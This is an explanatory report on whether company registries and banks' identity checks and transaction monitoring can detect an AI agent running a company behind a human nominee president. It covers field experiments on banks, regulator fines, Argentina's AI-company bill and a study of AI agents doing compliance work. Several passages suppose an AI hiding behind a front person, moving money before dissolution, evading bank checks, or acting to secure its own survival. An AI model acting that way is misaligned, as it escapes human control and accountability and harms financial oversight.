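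On detection, LoPucki wrote in 2018 that most American states sold anonymous companies and that the anonymity was perfect. The Corporate Transparency Act would have weakened this claim by requiring companies to name the people in control, although FinCEN would still have relied on honest reporting. But FinCEN exempted domestic companies in March 2025, so for them the claim is about as strong as it was in 2018.

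Bayern's argument could be challenged. Under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 days without members. His route works only if the operating agreement can override that provision, and a court might refuse to let a contract keep a company going without members. The route is harder still with a corporation, because Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires directors to be natural persons.

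Even if Bayern is right, a company can exist without a bank account. To complete an American bank's account application truthfully, a memberless LLC would have to appoint a human officer, which would put it in much the same position as Neil's company. LoPucki was mainly concerned with what states know when they register a company, but banks have to ask more than states do. The commentators he drew on expected autonomous businesses to take payment in online currencies, so they did not treat a bank account as essential.

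Andres Knobel, a beneficial ownership researcher at the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, is more reassuring about the present in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025). He writes that even if an AI creates and controls a company, there should be a human who ultimately benefits from the scheme. He does not expect this to last. He gives the example of an AI that someone asks to design an appealing shoe and that decides by itself to sell the shoes too, leaving a human only remotely connected to the company. He proposes that countries require every company to have at least one identifiable and liable human, both when it is formed and when it changes hands.

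Knobel and LoPucki agree that punishment will not deter an AI, but they differ on whether the law can respond. Knobel calls his solution simple, while LoPucki would expect some jurisdictions to reject it and companies to move there. Knobel partly concedes this when he warns that secrecy jurisdictions short of cash might allow AI agents to create companies directly. LoPucki's conclusion is less bleak than it sounds, because a bank in a strict country applies its own rules to customers from a lax one.

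Another reply is that existing law already makes somebody answerable. *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?*, a column in the Argentine business publication iProfesional, argues that using AI increases the responsibility of a company's managers, since they must document, audit and be able to explain what the system does. Courts can also identify responsible people behind an organisation that claims to have none. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* describes an American ruling that a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that runs itself through code on a blockchain, could be a general partnership, in which case its members would lose limited liability.

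These replies work for compensation. If Neil's company harms a customer, a court can hold Neil liable for signing whatever he was given. But liability does not give him control over the agent, and by the time a court rules, the company has already used its account.

### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

Argentina has come closest to legalizing companies without human managers. In May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 general companies law. In June he promoted the idea in the *Financial Times*, describing a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots. Human shareholders could take part but would not have to. He said such companies could not exist without limited liability.

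The bill would require more human involvement than the column suggested. It would create two new legal forms, the automated company and a company version of the DAO. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), the DAO form would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature, a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, and a human compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply.

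The automated company could operate without employees. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that the bill's original text also allowed its board to consist of AI agents, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. More than thirty civil society organisations asked the Senate to delete both forms. They argued that the article on automated companies leaves only a nominal legal representative as a façade, according to Minuto Uno's *Sociedades automatizadas y DAOs en la mira*. A bank following FATF's order would probably identify that representative as the person in control, so the bill could turn Neil's job into a standard legal role.

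The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied to Milei in the same newspaper that legal personality is an all-purpose key that would let AI agents into financial, economic and political systems, as quoted by La Nación (2026). This is somewhat overstated for finance, since a company also needs a human whom the bank can identify. His objection about accountability is harder to answer. He argues that prison is the strongest deterrent for human executives but would not deter an AI, which would be hard to keep from breaking the law if that secured its survival.

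Milei answered that the law already punishes companies without jailing them. According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, he wrote that bankruptcy, confiscation and forced liquidation could be powerful deterrents if an AI agent values its survival or its resources. He added that legal recognition would let the authorities monitor, fine or dissolve AI businesses that would otherwise operate outside the law.

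Both men assume the AI cares about its own survival, but they draw opposite conclusions. Milei's deterrent works only if the AI's prospects depend on that company. An AI that can form another company, or move its money out before a court dissolves the old one, loses little. His point about recognition is stronger, because a regulator is better off with a declared AI company than with one hidden behind Neil. But an AI with something to hide would have no reason to declare its company.

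The bill's opponents in the Senate included campaigners, a judge, a prosecutor and the country's main industrial association. The judge and prosecutor told committees that without an identifiable human there is nobody to hold responsible, and the association asked for the removal of both forms, according to Minuto Uno's *No hay imputación sin personas*. In August the government decided to amend the bill, and Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, said the changes would require automated companies to have responsible humans.

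The bill has not become law. Perfil's *Vandalismo rural y bullying* and Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II, el Senado aprobó* (2026) list what senators voted on in late November, in their last ordinary session of the year, and neither list includes the companies bill. The ordinary period ended on 30 November, so the Senate could take up the bill before the new year only in an extraordinary session, whose agenda the government sets.

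### Laws that keep AI out

Two US states, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence. These laws would stop a court or agency from treating an AI as a person in its own right. They do not obviously affect Bayern's route, in which the legal person is an ordinary LLC and the AI only makes the LLC's decisions.

Company law comes closer to banning AI managers. Besides Delaware's rule on directors, Britain requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person, and Germany requires the managing directors of its standard private company to be natural persons. An AI therefore cannot hold these offices. The main gap is American LLCs, whose managers generally need not be natural persons. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, proposed an explicit ban on AI systems owning property or serving as a director, officer or manager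 of any company.

Neil's form would stay the same even under Ohio's proposal, because he is the president and the AI holds no office. The closest thing to a rule against his conduct may be the duty of British directors to exercise independent judgement. A director who approves everything an AI proposes would probably breach it. But directors owe this duty to the company, so it is mainly for the company to enforce, and Neil's five investors are content.

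## Do banks and fintechs carry out the checks as the rules require?

The rules put Neil Garrity's name and identity document in a bank's files only if the bank applies them. International bodies have mostly judged compliance from each country's laws, which are a poor guide to what firms do. In *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), researchers posing as consultants asked 1,639 company formation firms in 176 countries to set up a company for them confidentially, then compared the answers with the grades FATF had given those countries. FATF had graded 156 countries on the duty of banks to identify customers and found none fully compliant, but these grades predicted almost nothing about how the firms behaved. Its grades for whether the authorities can trace a company's owner predicted slightly more, but explained less than 4 percent of the variation in the firms'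 behavior.

Three of the researchers, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, then ran a larger field experiment that included banks. A field experiment assigns differences at random, as a drug trial does, to people or organisations that are doing their normal work and do not know they are being studied. Most of the counts below come from the fullest account, a conference draft in *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021). The *American Journal of Political Science* later accepted the study as *Banking bad?*. The abstract of the final version gives the same rounded totals, over 15,000 emails to 5,000 banks, but its conclusions are milder than the draft's.

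### Twelve companies and 15,563 emails

The researchers set up a dozen companies and requested accounts for them. They chose the countries using the signs of risk that FATF tells banks to look for. Companies in Australia and New Zealand looked safe and served as the comparison. Those in Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh signalled a risk of corruption, and those in the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles signalled offshore secrecy. A trust and a company in Pakistan represented the risk of terrorist financing. The Pakistani company was still being registered after two years, which the emails disclosed. The other companies were from Britain, Delaware and California.

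A research assistant using a real name sent each email on behalf of a small consultancy, asking what an account would cost, how long it would take to open and which documents the bank would need. The emails did not mention the study, but they contained no false statements, because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. The consultancy's turnover was real and came from the research grants of its owner, one of the three researchers.

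The emails varied at random. The company could be in any of these countries, with a stated turnover of more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million over five years. Half of the emails had no further message. The others added one or more sentences, such as a reminder that international standards require the owner's identity documents, a mention of the penalties for breaking the rules, or a statement that the owner would not disclose his identity because secrecy was of the utmost importance.

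The list of banks came from SWIFT, the network that carries messages about international transfers. The researchers wrote to about 5,000 head offices and branches three times each, at least three months apart. They also wrote to about 7,000 intermediaries, the firms that form companies for customers and often arrange bank accounts for them. Two assistants independently sorted the answers into four categories, and a senior researcher settled any disagreements.

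| Outcome | What the bank did |
|---|---|
| No response | Sent nothing, or only an automatic reply |
| Refusal | Declined the business, with or without a reason |
| Compliant | Offered an account and asked for the beneficial owner's photo identity document |
| Non-compliant | Offered an account but did not ask for the owner's identity document, even after follow-up questions |

This is a generous definition of compliance. FATF also expects a bank to see the company's articles, its registered address and proof that it exists, and to have a verified copy of the owner's document. When Findley and colleagues applied this stricter standard to the first round of replies, they estimated that perhaps one bank in a thousand met it, which is partly why they relaxed the definition.

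### Whose passport the banks asked for

Banks replied to 3,532 of the 15,563 emails, or 22.7 percent. The 2020 draft gives preliminary figures for the first round, when about 5,000 emails brought roughly 1,000 replies. About half of the banks that replied refused to open an account. Of those willing to open one, 173 asked for the owner's identity document and 328 did not. These figures suggest that about two in three willing banks did not ask for the document that the rule is mainly about.

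Most of these banks did not offer accounts to just anyone who wrote in. Findley and colleagues noticed that banks concentrated on the company's director and the account's signatory. In the full data, about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that they had to be the owner's. This is a weakness because intermediaries sell nominee director services, and one nominee may serve hundreds of companies without knowing what they do or who owns them.

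The same weakness would matter for a company controlled by an AI. If a bank asks only for a passport from whoever signs, an unknowing signatory can satisfy it. She would not have to certify that she is in control, as Neil must on the American form, so the bank would have no false statement to hold against her or the company later.

Offshore banks answered about 30 percent of the first-round emails and banks elsewhere about 18 percent, perhaps because offshore banks are more used to foreign customers. Banks in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, refused more often than others but were less likely to ask for the owner's identity. Banks in developing countries were the most likely to offer an account without asking for the owner's identity.

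### How banks responded to risk and reward

FATF's central principle is the risk-based approach, which means banks should look harder at riskier customers. If banks followed it, the Pakistani trust and the secretive owner should have been asked for documents, refused or ignored more often than the Australian consultancy.

The demand for secrecy had the clearest effect of the added sentences. Banks refused more often, and fewer offered an account on any terms. They were also slightly more likely not to answer, although that result was only weakly significant. Terrorism risk had a similar effect, with more silence, more refusals and fewer offers of either kind. Banks were less likely to ask offshore companies for the owner's identity, by around 10 percent in the first round, although a tax haven should have made them more careful. Findley and colleagues considered whether banks trusted offshore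 registration agents to have done the checks already, or were deliberately going easy on secretive customers, and found neither explanation convincing.

Reminders of the international standard, of penalties or of the central bank's own rules made no clear difference to the answers. A company with a turnover of $30 million also got much the same answers as one with $500,000.

The researchers had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results. The scholars expected banks to be highly sensitive to risk, and they forecast many more effects, and much larger ones, than the experiment found. The result was therefore not obvious in advance, even to people who study the subject.

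In the draft, Findley and colleagues conclude that the risk-based approach has failed, because banks appear to accept or reject customers and then apply the same checks to everyone they accept. But the draft inconsistently reports both that secrecy and terrorism risk reduced the number of compliant replies and that the treatments made no difference to compliance. The final version's abstract, included in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, describes banks as "moderately responsive to risk", with small effects.

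The milder wording seems fairer, because refusing a customer who will not reveal the owner is correct under the rules. The small effect of most of the other warning signs is harder to excuse.

ICIJ, the journalists' network behind the Panama Papers, reported in *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* that banks "turn a blind eye" to risky customers. That suggests a motive, but the lack of any response to turnover is evidence against one.

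### Routines and the rival explanations

Findley and colleagues attribute the results to what they call organisational scripts. A large bank cannot let each employee decide from scratch how to treat each customer, so it writes manuals, checklists and standard replies. Employees sort each request into a category and send the matching reply. Many of the emails Findley and colleagues received were generic and clearly followed a template. Asking every applicant for a passport is easy to make routine, but checking whether the passport belongs to the real owner is much harder, because ownership can take so many forms.

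The main rival explanation is the economist's model in which a bank weighs the expected profit from a customer against the expected cost of a fine. It predicts that banks will respond to both risk and reward, but they responded weakly to risk and not at all to reward. A more cynical version is that banks don't care about crime and hope regulators won't notice. This could explain the weak response to risk, but such banks should also have been keener on a customer with sixty times the turnover. *Banking bad?* also tests a model from behavioural economics, which fits some of the results but in places predicts larger effects than the experiment found.

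The evidence for scripts is weaker than the draft suggests. If large organisations ignore risk because their routines leave no room for judgement, small firms with few routines should be more sensitive to it. Findley and colleagues predicted this for the intermediaries, many of which have only a handful of staff, but the intermediaries were even less sensitive to risk than the banks. The economic model predicted this indifference, since regulators rarely punish intermediaries. The turnover result has a weakness too, because $30 million over five years may be too little to interest a large international bank. The final abstract reports only "suggestive support" for the explanation based on routines.

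In 2019, David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, made a similar point about banks' preventive measures, saying that "all too often it just becomes a tick-box process" (quoted in Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*).

If routines explain much of what banks do, they would help an AI-controlled company that looks ordinary. Staff following a routine request the same documents each time, and the company can supply them through its signatory. The routine doesn't help staff notice slightly odd answers from an applicant whose papers are in order, because that takes judgement.

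### What the emails cannot show

Three-quarters of the banks did not reply. A bank may have judged the customer too risky, or it may never answer emails from abroad. To tell which, the researchers had first sent every bank a harmless question about its services, and roughly 75 percent did not answer that either. So most of the banks that did not reply probably had reasons unrelated to risk. The researchers also phoned 95 of the banks that had not answered and failed to get through to more than three-quarters of them.

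A bank that answers an email with a short list of documents may still ask for more once it receives an application, and enhanced due diligence normally happens at that later stage. This particularly weakens the finding on risk, because an employee answering a general enquiry has little reason to tailor the list to the customer's country. The researchers planned to test the later stages by opening some of the accounts and sending money between them, but the results described here cover only the emails.

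The companies told the truth about themselves. Nobody forged a document, used a stolen identity or posed as the owner, so the experiment could not measure whether banks detect lies. It measured how often banks ask the right question, which is only the first step in checking someone like Neil, who would answer with his own name.

Account opening has also changed. By January 2020 the researchers had finished only the first round, and the American duty to identify the owners of companies had applied since May 2018. Joan's fintech had an online form that would not go through without the owners' details, so no employee had to remember which documents to request. Such a form prevents the most common failure in the experiment, but applicants can still enter false details. As applications move online, fewer applicants meet anyone who might doubt them. The experiment also covered enquiries from abroad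 to banks on the SWIFT list, and a small company applying at home may get a different answer.

Inspectors, who can read the files, have found similar problems. In 2011 Britain's financial regulator surveyed how banks handled customers with a high risk of money laundering. Findley and colleagues report that a third of the banks failed to establish who really owned a corporate account even where the risk was very high, and over half did not carry out the extra checks the law required. Some banks explained that the customers were "very nice" or came from a respectable family. The survey is old, but it looked at actual accounts, so the weak checks found in the experiment are unlikely to result only from its use of emails.

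### Firms that sell companies, ten years apart

Findley and colleagues ran an earlier experiment on the intermediaries in 2010 and 2011 and repeated it in 2020 and 2021. In both rounds, fictitious consultants asked about the price and paperwork for a shell company, which they said they wanted for reasons such as tax and confidentiality. Comparing the rounds gives a rough idea of whether a decade of new rules on ownership changed anything. The figures in the table are shares of all approaches.

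| Intermediary's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for a certified identity document | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for an identity document without certification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no identity document | 8.7% | 10% |

More firms refused in the second round, but among those still willing to sell, the share that asked for no identification rose from about 30 to about 40 percent. Findley and colleagues also calculate that a customer would have to approach ten firms on average to find one that asks for no documents, down from eleven. They rightly call their conclusions tentative. The two rounds drew on different lists of firms, some firms had closed in between, and the second list may have included more that serve only domestic customers. Still, the figures rule out a large improvement.

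Firms in rich countries did worse than firms in tax havens. In the first round a customer would have needed more than 25 approaches offshore and about ten in the OECD. American intermediaries mostly ignored the emails, but of the 660 that replied, 274 offered a company without asking for any identification, and only 62 asked for some. Offshore firms may have done better because their governments had tightened the law under pressure from rich countries. A country's score for its rules on paper in 2010 accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in how firms behaved, though FATF's own grades were a weaker predictor in the 2017 study.

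Ownership registers were the main reform of that decade, but they may have changed little because at first they accepted information without verification. The British register accepted an owner named Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Britain's new identity checks should stop such entries. The United States, where intermediaries did worst, has since exempted domestic companies from its register.

### Starling, Monzo and an American sponsor bank

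Starling and Monzo are British "challenger" banks, which operate mainly through phone apps and compete with the older high-street banks. Both grew very quickly, and regulators found that the banks' checks had not kept up with that growth.

Starling, a British challenger bank, grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, reviewed challenger banks in 2021 and identified serious concerns about Starling's controls. Starling agreed to take on no new high-risk customers until it had improved them, but between September 2021 and November 2023 it opened over 54,000 accounts for 49,000 such customers. According to Retail Banker International, the bank itself discovered that it had broken the agreement and reported this to the FCA. In January 2023 Starling also found that its automated system had been checking customers against only a fraction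 of the sanctions list since 2017. The FCA fined it £28,959,426, reduced from nearly £41 million because the bank settled.

The FCA fined Monzo £21,091,300 in July 2025. Monzo's customer base had grown nearly tenfold between 2018 and 2022, to over 5.8 million. From October 2018 to August 2020, its controls fell short at every stage, from collecting information on new customers to assessing their risk and monitoring payments. It accepted some customers who gave well-known London landmarks as their address. Monzo agreed to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers, but signed up over 34,000 of them between August 2020 and June 2022.

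In the American case, Metropolitan Commercial Bank of New York issued prepaid card accounts through MovoCash, a fintech that marketed them under its own brand. In 2020 criminals opened such accounts and used them to move more than $300 million in illegally obtained unemployment benefits. In October 2023 the Federal Reserve fined the bank about $14.5 million for breaking the customer identification rules and supervising its partner poorly. New York's financial regulator fined it a further $15 million. Both regulators held the bank responsible under the rules described earlier.

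| Case | Scale | Penalty | What broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling | Over 54,000 accounts for 49,000 high-risk customers | £29.0 million | Sanctions screening, and the limit on high-risk customers |
| Monzo | Over 34,000 high-risk customers | £21.1 million | Customer information, risk assessment and monitoring |
| Metropolitan Commercial Bank | More than $300 million in illegally obtained benefits | About $29.5 million to two regulators | Identity checks, and oversight of the fintech |

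These cases are weak evidence of how common failures are, because regulators publish the worst they find. They are not specifically about companies, and the American accounts belonged to individuals. But they show which parts of the process fail when a provider grows faster than its controls, and these failures are more basic than those in the email experiment. Software should catch an implausible address or an incomplete sanctions list. A bank can also carry out the opening checks properly and fail later, as NatWest did when a gold dealer paid in far more cash than it had forecast.

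An AI-controlled company with a genuine signatory and an ordinary address would have passed the checks that failed in these cases, even if those checks had worked. It might have fallen under the limit on high-risk customers if the bank took it for a shell company, but Starling and Monzo both accepted that limit and then kept opening accounts for customers it excluded.

### When software does the reviewing

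Starling's software screened all its customers against the same incomplete list for more than five years. Unlike an employee's forgotten check, a software fault affects every file, and the results look normal until somebody examines the settings. However, a bank can correct the software once and then screen all its customers again, as Starling later did with its past transactions.

AI agents could in principle do more than compare names. They can read a whole application, question the applicant and follow up on inconsistent answers, which takes judgement that a bank's routines discourage its staff from using. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, tested whether agents can do such work while following a bank's rules. Each agent played a retail bank analyst chatting with a simulated customer. It could look up records, run checks and act on the account, and a program compared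 its actions with a manual of ten rules.

The test had five basic cases. In the first, the application was clean and the agent should have approved it. In the second, the agent had to ask where the customer's money came from. In the third, the customer's name resembled one on a sanctions list, and the agent had to freeze the account and refer the case upwards. In the fourth, the agent had to uncover a hidden beneficial owner through questions, screen that person and then refer the case. In the fifth, the customer shared a name with a politically exposed person (someone in a prominent public position) but had a different birth date and nationality, so the agent should have cleared him. Li and Wang turned these into 100 variants by changing the details. For example, lowering a holding company's stake from 26 to 24 percent could reverse the correct answer.

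They ran the cases with a single agent, with a chain of three agents for intake, research and decision, and with a coordinator that delegated tasks to other agents. In the chain and the delegated set-up, an agent saw only the written summary that another passed to it. The table covers the cases where a fact had to pass through two handovers, and counts the relevant facts that agents found but left out of their summaries.

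| Set-up | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0 of 16 | 0 of 27 |
| Chain of three agents | 9 of 16 | 1 of 30 |
| Coordinator with subordinates | 22 of 26 | 1 of 18 |

In the hidden-owner case, the weaker model, Qwen2.5-32B, found the key fact in 10 of 25 runs when a coordinator delegated the work. In eight of those ten, the summary left out the fact and nobody screened the owner. The same kind of omission also hurt innocent customers. When the mismatched birth date was left out, the deciding agent treated a harmless person as a risk.

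The agents did the job, kept to the rules and referred the right cases in only 8 of 596 runs, or 1.3 percent. This rate is a very poor guide to what a bank could achieve today, because both models are small or old next to the best systems of 2026, almost half of the runs ended before the agent had finished, and the simulated customer responded to particular phrases, so a good question in the wrong words could fail. Li and Wang say they have not shown the effect in frontier models. GPT-4.1 mini lost far fewer facts than the weaker model, which suggests that the problem may shrink as models improve.

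The finding about handovers is more likely to last, because it does not depend entirely on the model. When one agent handles the whole file, no facts can be lost in handovers between colleagues. Fintechs and sponsor banks also divide the work between them, and the bank may see only what the fintech passes on. If a reviewer at Joan's fintech noticed after the sale that Neil could not explain his own prices, that doubt would help the sponsor bank only if somebody wrote it down and sent it on.

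The hidden owner in Li and Wang's test is a named person whom an agent can find and screen. Neil's company has no such person, so a reviewer could follow all ten rules correctly and approve it.

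## Can account activity show that the stated owner is not in charge?

Once a bank has opened Neil Garrity's account, it sees every payment his company makes and receives, and it can compare them with what he said the company does.

### What the bank expects

The comparison starts from the expected-activity profile, which can be almost empty for a low-risk customer. For riskier customers, the FFIEC suggests asking where the company mainly trades, whether its payments will cross borders, how large they will be, how much cash it handles and who its main customers and suppliers are.

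A careful bank might have written this about Joan Pruitt's company when she applied:

| Part of the profile | Pruitt Scheduling | A deviation that might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | About $9,000 in the first month, then slow growth | $200,000 in a month |
| Counterparties | One payment processor pays in; hosting and software firms receive money | Transfers from unrelated individuals |
| Countries | United States | Regular payments abroad |
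| Cash | None | Any large cash deposit |
| Payment types | Card payouts, ordinary bank transfers | Large sums that leave the day they arrive |

### From an odd payment to a report

A large bank needs software to monitor all its payments. NatWest, one of Britain's largest banks, pleaded guilty to monitoring failures in 2021, and the FCA's *Agreed Statement of Facts* in the case describes how one such system worked. Some of its rules looked for specific things, such as unusually large cash deposits. Another part of the system compared each account with its own past activity and with similar accounts.

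Neither method requires the customer's forecast. FinCEN allows banks to build the profile into their software or to consult it only after an alert, to help judge whether the activity is suspicious. The forecast may therefore go unused until an investigator reviews an alert.

Employees can raise alerts too. An investigator looks at the account, the file and public sources, and may ask the customer or the customer's contact at the bank for an explanation. If the explanation is satisfactory, the investigator closes the alert. If not, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the authorities, which it is not allowed to reveal to the customer, and keeps watching the account. FFIEC has examiners check that banks escalate accounts with repeated reports and consider closing them. This process depends mostly on the explanation, and the NatWest case shows how badly relying on it can go wrong.

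### Fowler Oldfield and NatWest

Fowler Oldfield, a gold dealer in Bradford, opened its NatWest account in November 2011. NatWest had first turned the company down because of its line of business, but accepted it after the relationship manager, the employee responsible for the customer, applied again with more information. The bank rated the company high-risk and told the manager to check after six months that the account's activity was as expected. The bank has found no record that he did.

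| | What the bank's files said | What the account did |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | Sales of £15 million a year, revised to £30 million in October 2013 | About £365 million in deposits over five years |
| Cash | "We will not handle any cash for this business" | About £264 million of the deposits were in cash |
| Direction of payments | Cash out to buy gold, bank transfers in from its sale | From November 2013, cash in and transfers out |
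| Countries | United Kingdom only | £78,000 in payments to Hong Kong, Belgium, Ireland and Italy by November 2013 |

The promise about cash was ambiguous, because the manager may have meant deposits, withdrawals or both. Within a month NatWest had put the company on a scheme for delivering cash. The rise in monthly cash deposits was clear, from £148,760 in November 2013 to £2.35 million the following June. At the peak, Fowler Oldfield paid in up to £1.8 million a day.

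Between November 2012 and June 2016, NatWest staff filed 11 internal reports about Fowler Oldfield, and the software raised 10 alerts. A cash centre in north-east England reported a musty smell and large numbers of Scottish banknotes, which were unusual for a Bradford firm. In Walsall, the money arrived in bin liners that broke under its weight. A manager in Basingstoke later told the FCA that it was the most suspicious activity he had seen in his career. Yet NatWest filed no suspicious activity report on the company until it learned of a police investigation in June 2016.

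The main reason is that investigators accepted the relationship manager's word. They asked him in six investigations, and in many of the others they reused an answer he had given before. In April 2014 he wrote that the company's activity had been "pretty much consistent throughout", although its monthly cash deposits had grown more than twelvefold in five months. He added that the volumes matched the bank's expectations, but none of the account-opening documents mentioned large cash deposits. By March 2016 he had changed the file so that it matched the payments, stating that turnover was about £100 million, 90 percent of it in cash, and that this was common in the sector.

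Until February 2015 investigators could not open the system that held the company's forms and risk rating, so they would have struggled to check his answers. The rating was also wrong. In December 2013 a bulk re-rating of customers had moved Fowler Oldfield from high risk to low, possibly because somebody had changed the description of its trade from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores". In April 2014 the manager raised the rating only to medium.

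The software also had faults. When couriers delivered cash straight to the cash centres, it recorded the cash as cheques, which it treated as less risky. This affected at least £165 million of the company's deposits, and the repair eventually cost about £8,500. For 15 months from June 2014, no rule aimed at cash or cheque deposits applied to the company's main account, and over £90 million in cash went through it. The system also allowed only 70 users at once, so in late 2015 staff could work through about 6,500 alerts a month while 9,000 arrived. NatWest responded by switching off rules that had produced few reports to the authorities. FFIEC warns against fitting the number of alerts to the staff available. The bank's test was circular, since a rule that correctly picked out Fowler Oldfield would have scored zero as long as investigators kept closing its alerts.

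In *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) v National Westminster Bank Plc*, the sentencing judge, Cockerill (2021), also pointed out that the algorithm learned from past results, so each alert that an investigator closed made the next one less likely.

At least one specialist reached the right answer. In September 2014 a manager in the bank's financial intelligence unit wrote that the explanations gave her "grave concern" and that there was enough suspicion to report the customer. Nobody entered her analysis in the database. The analyst who handled the next staff report did not know about it and closed the case after the relationship manager said he was comfortable. Li and Wang found that AI agents lost facts in much the same way when one passed a file to another.

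The court fined NatWest £264.8 million after taking a third off £397 million for its guilty plea (Hone, 2022, *R (The Financial Conduct Authority) v National Westminster Bank plc*). Cockerill accepted that the bank had not deliberately flouted the rules and that its systems were broadly designed in line with industry guidance. In the US, a proposed rule described in FinCEN's *Program NPRM FactSheet* (2026) would have supervisors distinguish a badly designed anti-money-laundering programme from one that a bank operates badly. Most of NatWest's failures were in how it operated its programme.

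This case involved one customer at one bank a decade ago and was serious enough to reach a criminal court, so it is weak evidence of how often monitoring fails. But the failure came after the alerts, when someone had to judge whether an explanation was true. An AI-controlled company would face the same judgment if its payments ever raised an alert.

### The same data with an AI in charge

Suppose Pruitt Scheduling now has 400 dental practices as customers. Each month it receives $24,000 from its payment processor and pays a hosting firm, an AI provider, an advertising platform, Neil's salary and the five investors. The agent still makes the decisions and Neil still approves them. The bank statement could be the same if Neil had made every decision himself.

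Three kinds of sign might turn up in account data, and monitoring was built for the first.

| Kind of sign | What it might look like | How common it is in honest firms |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Cash that does not fit the trade; money that arrives and leaves at once; payments to unrelated businesses | Uncommon, and often explicable |
| Automation | Payments at night or at exact intervals; many tiny purchases; invoices paid within seconds | Very common |
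| No human in control | An owner who never draws money; profits that pile up; letters that nobody answers | Fairly common, especially in young or neglected companies |

Signs of automation do little to help a bank tell whether the stated owner is in charge. Payroll programs, subscription billing and online advertising have moved money automatically for years, and Meow, the fintech described earlier, already invites AI agents to complete its applications. A bank that treated automation as suspicious would be investigating most of its business customers, and it still couldn't rely on automation to distinguish an AI-controlled company from an AI-operated one, since both can look equally automated.

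The third kind is the one that matters here, and it may leave no trace at all. Payments show amounts, dates and counterparties. They do not show who decided on them. Bayes' rule makes the difficulty exact. Let $A$ mean that an AI controls the company, $H$ that a human does, and $x$ the payments the bank has seen. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(H \mid x)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid H)}.$$

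If an AI and a human would be equally likely to make the payments a bank sees in an account, those payments don't help the bank tell which of them is in control, even after years of monitoring.

Even a sign that distinguished AI-controlled companies from those run by humans could still produce mostly false alerts, because AI-controlled companies are rare. If a hypothetical bank had a million company accounts, ten of them AI-controlled, and the sign appeared in 90 percent of those ten and 1 percent of the rest, it would flag nine of the ten along with about 10,000 companies that have a human in charge. NatWest's investigators could have worked through that many alerts in about six weeks, but only about one in 1,100 would have been right. A sign this accurate would be remarkable, and nobody has shown that one exists.

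Monitoring is more likely to work if the AI changes what the company does. FinCEN says a bank should update its information on a customer after changes such as cross-border transfers for no apparent reason or a significant unexplained change in the volume of activity. If the agent moved Pruitt Scheduling into a new trade, multiplied its sales in a month or began converting its income into cryptocurrency, it could set off the same alerts as a human owner who did so. The alert would not show who was in control, but it would give the bank a reason to ring Neil. Comparing activity with past behaviour helps less if the agent has run the company since the account opened, because the account's history is then the agent's own.

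If an investigator suspected that Neil only passes on decisions, it wouldn't be obvious what the bank should report. Suspicious activity reports exist mainly for suspected crime, and the company sells a real product and pays its bills. The bank could reopen the question of who controls the company, but Neil would still be the person named on the American form because he is still the president.

### When the bank speaks to the owner

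Talking to a customer can reveal things that payments do not. A bank can do this after an alert, when it requests documents, when the customer applies for a loan, or during a review, whether scheduled or prompted by an event such as a change of directors.

How often banks review a customer depends mostly on risk and size. NatWest's policy required a review of high-risk customers at least once a year. Staff had to look for changes in the company's structure and confirm its risk rating. In the United States, the FFIEC says banks have no categorical duty to update customer information periodically. It lists events that may justify a review, including unexplained changes in activity, new owners, bad press, a police inquiry and the time since the last review. Apart from the passage of time, a small software company with steady income might go for years without any of these.

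Neil's company would probably not have a relationship manager either, because it takes in less than $300,000 a year. Fowler Oldfield's relationship manager looked after about 50 customers in a division for businesses with a turnover of £1 million to £25 million. If the bank had a question about the account, it might email Neil.

Email is a poor test of control because Neil could pass the bank's question to the agent and forward the reply. Requests for documents are not much better, because the company's invoices and contracts are genuine. On the telephone he would have to answer for himself. He knows what the company sells and what it charges, but he may not know why it dropped its old hosting firm in March, what it would do if its largest customer left, or why advertising costs doubled. An owner who runs the business can usually give a reason, good or bad, for a recent decision.

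There are innocent explanations for a vague answer. Plenty of owners leave the finances to a bookkeeper or a spouse, and a nervous one may sound evasive. Neil might also do well if the agent had briefed him, though being able to repeat a reason is not the same as having decided. The result would also depend on which of the four cases described at the start the bank was dealing with:

- An unknowing signatory is the most likely to give the truth away. She has nothing to hide, and would probably say that she needs to ask the founder. The bank could then ask to speak to him.
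- An informed front person knows which questions to expect, and can prepare.
- With a false or stolen identity, the bank cannot be sure that there is a person on the line at all, because software can now hold a conversation in a convincing voice.

If no natural person is behind the company, the bank has nobody to call, though it should have found this out when the company applied.

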